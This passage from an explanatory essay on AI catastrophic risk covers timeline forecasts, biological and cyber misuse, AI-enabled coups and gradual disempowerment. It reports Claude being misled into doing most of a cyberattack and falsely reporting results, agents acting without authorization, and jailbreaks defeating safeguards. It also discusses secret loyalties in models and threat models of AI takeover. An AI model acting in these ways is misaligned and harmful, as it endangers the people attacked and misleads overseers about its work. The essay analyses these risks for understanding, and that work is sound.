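Other forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can do, usually using the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, although METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

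Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over several years. A month of full-time work is about 10,000 minutes, or five and a half doublings from GPT-5's horizon. Models would reach that horizon in early 2028 if it doubled every five and a half months, and in mid-2027 if it doubled every four. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cut the group's estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Largely for this reason, the forecasters now expect an "automated coder" sooner. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

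In August, the same group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up as developers add computation and better methods. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

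AI Futures has moved its forecast both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI automate programming in 2027. By the end of 2025, progress had been slower than in the scenario and Kokotajlo was speaking of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the third revision of 2026, published in November as *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence is a METR report that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is automating part of the research. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, the chance of an acceleration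 this large by November was less than 4 per cent. The acceleration justifies revising the forecast, but given the group's record, there is little reason to trust the new date to within a year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks the group has gone too far. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, rising to 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Its reasons for the later dates include a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028 and the possibility that present methods have a flaw that other limitations still hide.

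Larger panels expect later dates. In July 2026, the forecasts on the public site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding "general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. FRI's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. AI Impacts' respondents had to consider every task, including physical ones, yet they gave an earlier date, 2042. The groups therefore disagree for reasons other than their definitions.

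### Why an earlier date might raise the risk

If powerful AI arrives ten years sooner, there are ten fewer years to research how to make it safe and to build institutions that can regulate it. Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 account described catastrophes without a sudden takeoff, has become more worried about the near future. In September 2026, he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). According to Mowshowitz, by November Christiano thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause.

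Forecasts from FRI's panel support the argument about institutions. The panel also estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gives a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. So if the decisive systems arrive in 2027, probably none of these governments will ever have restricted a release, whereas by 2042 at least one will probably have had years of practice. But governments also respond to danger, which can make them act sooner. In June 2026, shortly after the panel answered, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Both were already on the market, so this didn't count as restricting a release, but it was a faster reaction than the forecasts might suggest.

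The harm from losing a year also depends on which year is lost. Before language models existed, nobody could test whether a training method makes a language model honest. A year of work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones is probably worth several years of abstract work. The argument from lost time is therefore strongest if capability rises so quickly that researchers have little time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

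An earlier date also leaves less time for another kind of AI to arrive first. Suppose, with an invented rate, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that some quite different design overtakes language models. If *n* is the number of years until AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the probability that another design gets there first is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 54 per cent over the 38 years from the 2022 survey to its forecast date of 2060, 30 per cent over the 18 years from the 2024 survey to its forecast date of 2042, and 6 per cent over three years. Shorter timelines therefore increase the share of the pathways that run through language models, unless, as some researchers hold, language models can never reach superintelligence.

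The effect on total risk depends on which kind of AI is more dangerous. In this respect, the rise of language models should reassure anyone who thinks that a seed AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that language models are easier to control, but it should alarm anyone who expects a later design to be easier to understand.

The early arrival of capable AI also affects some pathways more than others. A takeover could follow soon after AI becomes capable of it, but gradual disempowerment takes longer because it requires companies and governments to hand over their work. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 25 per cent chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. So if capability arrives ten years early, society loses ten years of preparation for a takeover, but it may still have a decade to notice that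 it is becoming dependent on machines.

### The case for starting early

Early progress might be safer than later progress if it is also gradual. While computing power is scarce, the first very capable systems need a large share of the world's best chips, so nobody can run many copies of them, and each improvement takes more money and hardware. People also encounter weak versions years before strong ones.

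A delay could make the eventual arrival of AI more sudden. Suppose nobody works out how to build such systems for another ten years, while the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The same budget would then buy 16 times as much computation. A developer who found the method could immediately run 16 copies for every one that was affordable before, or train a much larger system, and people would have no experience with anything in between. Researchers call such a stock of unused computing power an overhang.

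The argument assumes that computing power tightly limits AI progress. AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computation had fallen less, but that data, funding, better algorithms and researchers' effort had also contributed substantially. If algorithms can improve quickly on existing chips, scarce hardware gives less protection. Early progress also attracts money for more chips, so it may shorten the period of scarcity that was supposed to make it safe.

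Most importantly, the argument applies to progress that is both early and gradual, and progress can come early without being gradual. The surveys are mildly reassuring on this point. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers gave a median chance of 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, so they brought the date forward without expecting a sharper jump after it. The newer METR report on Anthropic is less reassuring, because if progress has already doubled in speed, each further year of early development allows less time for study than the last.

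AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent preferred faster progress. In December 2024, each view had 34 per cent support. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed, but the surveys don't establish a trend, because people can want to slow the most advanced systems and still hope for faster progress in AI generally.

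### Slow and rapid progress compared

The most direct estimates of how speed affects risk come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two versions of the world in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end.

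| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures would cover a plague that killed a billion people, even if the survivors could rebuild, but not a gradual, permanent loss of human influence in which nobody died. They therefore don't measure the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control, and comparing them with AI Impacts' 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment is of little use. It is more useful to compare the two rows with each other, since the event is the same in both.

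To see what a change in timelines would do to the total, suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities and that *r* is the probability of rapid progress. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 is then

P(catastrophe) = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 2%

If *r* is 10 per cent, the total is 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 per cent. If language models raise *r* to 25 per cent, the total is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 per cent. The risk grows by more than two-fifths, but only by 1.2 percentage points. Each percentage point added to *r* adds 0.08 points to the total. Someone certain of rapid progress would still put the total at only 10 per cent, so on these figures expecting faster progress cannot by itself make a sceptic expect disaster.

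The values of *r* are invented, and many speeds between the two are possible. The formula also combines medians that may come from different panel members, so the result may not match what any of them believes. It shows roughly how much the total would change if timelines changed and nothing else did.

That proviso is the main difficulty. A conditional forecast gives the probability of catastrophe in worlds where progress happens to be rapid. It doesn't give the effect of making progress faster or slower, because rapid worlds differ from slow ones in other ways too, and those differences alone could produce the same forecasts. The panel's explanations do suggest that speed matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, although some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules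 before a very large one occurred.

Suppose, for example, that the danger from AI comes from a race between countries in which developers skip safety tests. The risk by 2100 is 12 per cent if there is a race and 1 per cent if there isn't, whatever the speed of progress. Because races make progress faster, there is a race in 80 per cent of the rapid worlds and in 10 per cent of the slow ones. The risk is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8 per cent in rapid worlds and 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 per cent in slow ones, which is almost exactly what the panel forecast. In this example, a chip shortage that slowed everyone down but left the race going would not reduce the risk, while a treaty that ended the race would reduce it to 1 per cent even if progress stayed rapid.

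## Misuse of widely available models

For people to cause a catastrophe with AI, the AI has to do roughly what they ask. In the seed AI story it obeys nobody, so a terrorist or dictator who switched on the first powerful system would lose control of it along with everyone else. Language models instead give people useful and mostly obedient AI for years before any system could take over by itself. The argument that this makes misuse more probable has five premises:

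1. Language models contain expert knowledge that could help someone kill a very large number of people.
2. They do what their users ask.
3. Companies sell them to the public, or release them for download, before any AI could take over by itself.
4. Some users want to cause mass harm.
5. Safeguards and defences fail often enough for some of those users to succeed.

Large language models are widely available, but how obedient they are depends on who is using them. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, to block any that slip through. Users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past both, and someone who runs an AI company or has downloaded a model can train the refusals away. However, AI agents have acted without authorization, so a plotter couldn't rely on one completely.

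There is little evidence about motive. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* claims that plenty of people are willing to ask AI for deadly pathogens, but such a request may be a joke or a test. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer example of intent to kill. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed before it killed commuters in Tokyo with nerve gas in 1995. Such groups are rare, but better technical advice might have made this one far more dangerous.

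AI could lower the barriers for attackers without training, or it could raise the ceiling on the harm that skilled attackers can do. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, distinguishes between these two effects. Most of the debate has been about attackers without training.

### Biological weapons

The largest laboratory test of whether language models help beginners found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from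 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So after the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though most never finished. The results therefore fit a modest benefit better than none, and they make a tenfold benefit from these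 models very improbable.

By contrast, language models have made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems that people solve at a computer. A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

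Bad advice from the models was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, used the participants' conversations and notebooks to re-examine a planning stage that requires only a computer. The trial had recorded 56 people with language models as getting an important part of this stage right, but only 29 followed a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29. The higher figure probably makes the practical work look too easy, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the analysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

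*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns against treating inexperience as a security measure. The trial gives this warning some support, because about one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet for help. If an attack required only those tasks, attacks would probably be more common. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a whole project. Those omitted steps may stop most attackers, or very few people may try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues more generally that it is hard to identify the barriers to an attack and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

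Forecasters have tried to connect these capabilities with the danger itself. For Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these answers from the median expert:

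| Assumption | Annual probability of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert should then have raised their estimate of the annual risk fivefold. However, the test measures answers to questions, and the laboratory trial suggests that good answers do little to help beginners with practical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial's results.

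The same forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from language models, the probability of a large outbreak would be twice as high. This allows a rough calculation. Suppose that risk grows as a fixed power *k* of the benefit. Then 5ᵏ = 2, which makes *k* about 0.43, and a benefit of 1.4 multiplies the risk by

1.4^0.43 ≈ 1.16

An annual risk of 0.3 per cent would become about 0.35 per cent. The power law is an assumption, and the forecasters' fivefold case describes a correlation, not a measured effect. But this increase is far smaller than the fivefold rise in the table, and it better reflects what the trial implies about beginners.

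AI companies have had to decide on safeguards before such evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had found that its model could do this, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models that gave participants so little help in the trial. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, criticizes the companies' own tests as opaque and says they arguably leave out important physical obstacles.

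### Experts and beginners

A trial of beginners may also test the wrong people. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that experts will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. By the time beginners can complete the work, experts will have had the same help for much longer, so a safety threshold based on beginners would give a late warning.

The available results fit this argument, though they come from planning exercises rather than laboratory work. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 biologists, those with access to the company's models averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* predicts that AI agents will help experts further by letting them test and refine many more designs.

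On the other side, beginners are far more numerous. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* estimates that top programmes have trained only a few hundred virologists, none of whom has wanted to start a pandemic. If language models gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the article argues, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. The expected number of successful attacks from any group each year is

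*N* × *m* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people in the group, *m* is the share who try in a given year and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. With 500 experts and 200 million users, the users are the greater danger unless an expert is more than 400,000 times as likely to try and succeed. An expert might well be, since most users have no laboratory and no idea where to begin.

The forecast of growth by orders of magnitude therefore depends on *s* rising enormously for ordinary users. In the trial, which provided a laboratory, *s* rose by a factor of about 1.4. The most worrying group may be people with intermediate expertise, such as biology graduates, who greatly outnumber top virologists and can use a model's advice better than beginners can. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with them.

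Some of the danger from experts would exist without language models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which specialized AI designed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers trained that AI on genetic sequences, not human writing, and the newspaper notes that a relatively small model can be enough for this. Language models add to the danger mainly when they choose and operate the specialized tools for people who couldn't do so themselves. Attributing all biological risk from AI to language models would therefore exaggerate their effect on misuse.

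### Cyberattacks and downloadable models

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because hackers don't need a laboratory and have already used language models in real operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The group disguised the purpose of the work, and Claude then did most of it with little human direction. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported results it had not achieved. A month later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024.

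By October 2026, a model that anyone could download was capable of serious cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security patches for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the patches. Each attack cost about $1,000, which ordinary criminals can afford as well as governments.

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published its parameters. A company can watch how customers use a closed model, block some of them and improve its classifiers, but it can't supervise or recall a model that people run on their own computers. The safeguards on a closed model can therefore only delay misuse until an open-weight model can do the same things.

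According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cyber capability, the lag is six to seven months. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate, which would make the four-month lag nearly eight months. Some of that difference might arise because outside companies ran the open models badly during private tests.

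If developers keep publishing models at this pace, safeguards on a newly dangerous closed model would delay misuse by somewhere between four and eight months. That is long enough to repair much software, but not to install air-cleaning equipment in the world's buildings. The short delay also weakens the most reassuring forecast in the table above, in which safeguards reduced the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. Those safeguards included closed weights for the most advanced models and legally required checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The United States has since imposed new rules on such orders, according to Homeland Security Newswire, but open-weight developers are still only months behind the developers of closed models.

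### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too, and in software they have some advantages. They can work with the best closed models months before open-weight ones catch up, and a single repair protects every user who installs it. But in the Firefox result, publishing the repair revealed the flaw, and the AI could exploit it before the repair reached users. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in software therefore depends partly on how fast updates spread, which better AI may not change much.

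Defenders have a harder task in biology. AI can help to design vaccines and detect new diseases, but Noahpinion argues that people understand the human body less well than computer code and can't alter it as easily. A vaccine also has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach billions of people. Governments can avoid some of this delay if they prepare defences that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, before an outbreak. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

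In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra sets out a layered defence strategy that includes restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. If four layers each independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) would get through. But several layers can fail for the same reason. A model that helps someone plan an attack might also help them avoid detection, and a well-funded state can evade rules that stop a lone attacker.

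Estimates of how language models change the risk should count defenders' gains as well as attackers', without assuming that the two cancel out. Defenders have far more money and people, but they have to persuade institutions to act, whereas an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. For this reason, biological defence will probably lag behind for some years, even if AI eventually makes people safer from disease than before.

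### Mass death and extinction

Most successful attacks would fall far short of an AI catastrophe as defined at the start. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them, or damage society so badly that the survivors died out. No experiment with language models comes close to testing this.

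Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT quoted by Noahpinion, asks his colleagues not to assert confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilization. He argues that any particular design might fail, but that AI could give an attacker many attempts and vaccines would not reliably keep up. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish how probable such a collapse is or whether people could recover from it.

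The Aztec smallpox epidemic helps illustrate the difference between collapse and extinction. Transformer cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Many survived, but the disease helped the Spanish conquer them, and their state never recovered. A pandemic could similarly deprive humanity of its future without killing everyone if a surviving government or an AI system took permanent control afterwards. However, the Aztecs were conquered by outsiders, and a global pandemic would also weaken any human conqueror.

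In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described research on AI and biorisk as nascent and often speculative. The trial with 153 beginners has since made one part of that research much less speculative. Cyberattacks also provide strong evidence of an increase in serious harm. The case that misuse could lead to extinction still depends on arguments about future models and unusually capable attackers.

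### Seizing power with obedient AI

A permanent dictatorship would meet the definition of an AI catastrophe even if no one built a weapon that kills billions. Would-be dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on, such as military robots. Or a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

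A coup carried out with AI relies on the model's obedience even more than bioterrorism does. Language models make such a coup more plausible than it was in the seed AI story, because developers can already change much of a model's behaviour by training it further. Refusals offer little protection, because the people most likely to attempt the coup include those who decide what the model refuses.

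But Forethought's scenario assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields critical for seizing power. No such AI exists yet, so no trial can test the claim the way Hong and colleagues tested help for beginners. Humanity as a whole would lose its future only if a coup in one country led to control of the others and the regime lasted. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died or their supporters turned on them. An AI army might not turn on its ruler, which is the best reason to think such a regime could be permanent.

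An AI used to seize power might not stay loyal to the person using it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that this person has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI has goals of its own, the coup makes it easier for the AI to take over. The risk from coups therefore partly overlaps with the risk of misaligned takeover.

Wide availability gives terrorists more opportunities, but it makes a coup harder because exclusive access is difficult to keep when rivals have similar systems and open-weight models are only months behind. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several independent parties, while AI Frontiers proposes limiting expert-level virology skills to people with a genuine need for them. A government could do both by giving courts, legislatures and rival agencies access to powerful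 systems while keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities from the public. Closing all advanced models to outsiders would protect against terrorists but would give more power to the people best placed to stage a coup. If AI progress became fast enough, even a lead of four to eight months might be enough for one.

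## Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without a coup, if institutions stopped needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. In their account, no AI has to seek power and nobody has to plan the outcome. Companies, voters and officials make choices that seem sensible at the time, and each choice moves some work or decision from people to machines. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" here, like "slow" in "slow takeoff", may mean only a handful of years.

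### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also simply because the systems need them. An employer has to offer wages that attract workers, and a government that ruins its population loses taxpayers and soldiers. Because institutions have always needed people, nobody knows how well votes and consumer choice would work without that need.

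In the economy, companies replace employees when AI does the work better or more cheaply, and companies that refuse lose business to their rivals. Most people live on wages, so losing their jobs also reduces their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose workers earn 60 units in an economy of 100, and still earn 60 after the economy has grown to 1,000. They are no poorer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 6 per cent, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live.

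Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. A custom that destroyed everyone who adopted it therefore tended to die out with them. That check weakens once AI systems write much of what people read, and read and imitate one another's work. AI can then produce and test new ideas far faster than people can find out which ones harm them.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If most revenue came from taxes on AI companies and AI did the work of the civil service and the police, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely largely on oil revenue. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia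 and Oman, which keep their citizens comfortable by spending heavily on services and public jobs, but don't need their agreement and give them little say in government. Such revenue doesn't always make a state less accountable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

People who lose influence in one area can normally use another to regain it. Workers can vote for a government that taxes capital, and citizens whom the government ignores can strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens all these remedies at once. Suppose that the economy, culture and the state each offer an independent 50 per cent chance of correcting a serious loss of human influence. All three then fail in 12.5 per cent of cases (0.5³). If AI cuts each chance to 20 per cent, all three fail in about 51 per cent (0.8³). These figures are invented, and all three would fail more often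 if the failures tended to happen together.

### Collapse and loss of control

Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a related danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence extends its reach into everything and causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each damage some part of society, and the damage spreads and combines, weakening society until some trigger brings about a collapse from which it can't recover.

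In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Her story is much more violent than that of Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument also covers a rich and orderly world in which people no longer matter.

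Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. Connection explains why a failure would spread, but not why recovery would be impossible. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, also starts from harms that worsen one another. He assumes a world in which many human institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has the limitless ambition of the paperclip maximizer. He argues that AI could still reduce society's ability to solve problems. Unemployment causes unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust governments, wealth protects the powerful from harms they might otherwise prevent, and disinformation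 makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Bales describes a possible result, systemic control loss, that closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Groups that let AI make decisions outcompete groups that don't, until AI makes most of the decisions that shape society. Any group that then took decisions back from AI would fall behind. The AI systems could be very capable and still produce bad results. Many would serve one company or country at the expense of everyone else. Others would pursue what is easy to measure, such as economic output, instead of human wellbeing. Christiano raised this last worry in 2019.

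Bales leaves out most of the ways AI might help, because he wants to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. His paper therefore explains how it could happen but gives no basis for estimating how likely it is. He also argues that AI systems could more easily take over a society in this condition by force.

### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two requirements for the permanent disempowerment of people who are still alive. They must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on machines is not enough by itself, and neither is losing control temporarily. People who meet both requirements might still hold elections, if the results no longer changed anything.

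The probability of this pathway is therefore a product of three terms:

P(R) × P(L | R) × P(I | R, L)

Here R means that AI replaces people in most work and decisions, L means that people lose their influence as a result, and I means that the loss is irreversible. With invented probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the product is 3 per cent. If new evidence of rapid adoption raises the first probability to 80 per cent and the others stay the same, the product rises to 4.8 per cent. Even if replacement were certain, the product would be only 6 per cent. Someone who expects people to keep or regain control can therefore accept all the evidence that AI is spreading and still think this catastrophe improbable.

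Language models bear most directly on the replacement of people by AI. Earlier machines usually took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to others. A language model can do many kinds of office work, so it may also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move to. Most institutions also depend on language, since officials draft rules, managers give instructions and teachers explain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that even members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches.

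The way these models spread also fits the argument. Companies and individuals buy subscriptions, so no parliament has to decide that AI should replace people. The models improve over years, which gives employers time to reorganize around each version and let the old skills disappear. In the seed AI scenario, by contrast, one program takes control before anyone has had time to depend on it.

But the same slow, public spread gives people time to notice what is happening and object. Language models also do little physical work by themselves, and as long as an economy needs people for that work, those workers can bargain.

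### Adoption, jobs and code

Companies are adopting AI quickly, but the business effects are less clear. McKinsey (2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37 per cent. Adoption is lower across US firms as a whole, though it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

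The most discussed evidence on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no broad loss of jobs, but it did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap is what one would expect if AI were taking over the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners. However, interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes could have hurt young programmers in particular.

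AI developers have gone furthest in replacing their own work with AI. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate who was leading. A share of code also overstates the share of useful work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

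All these figures measure how much work AI does, not whether people can still change an institution's goals. A company could automate all its programming while its directors, customers and the courts kept as much power over it as before. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence itself in each part of society. One informative measure would be how often officials who disagree with an AI's recommendation overrule it, and what happens to those who do.

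### Handing judgement to a chatbot

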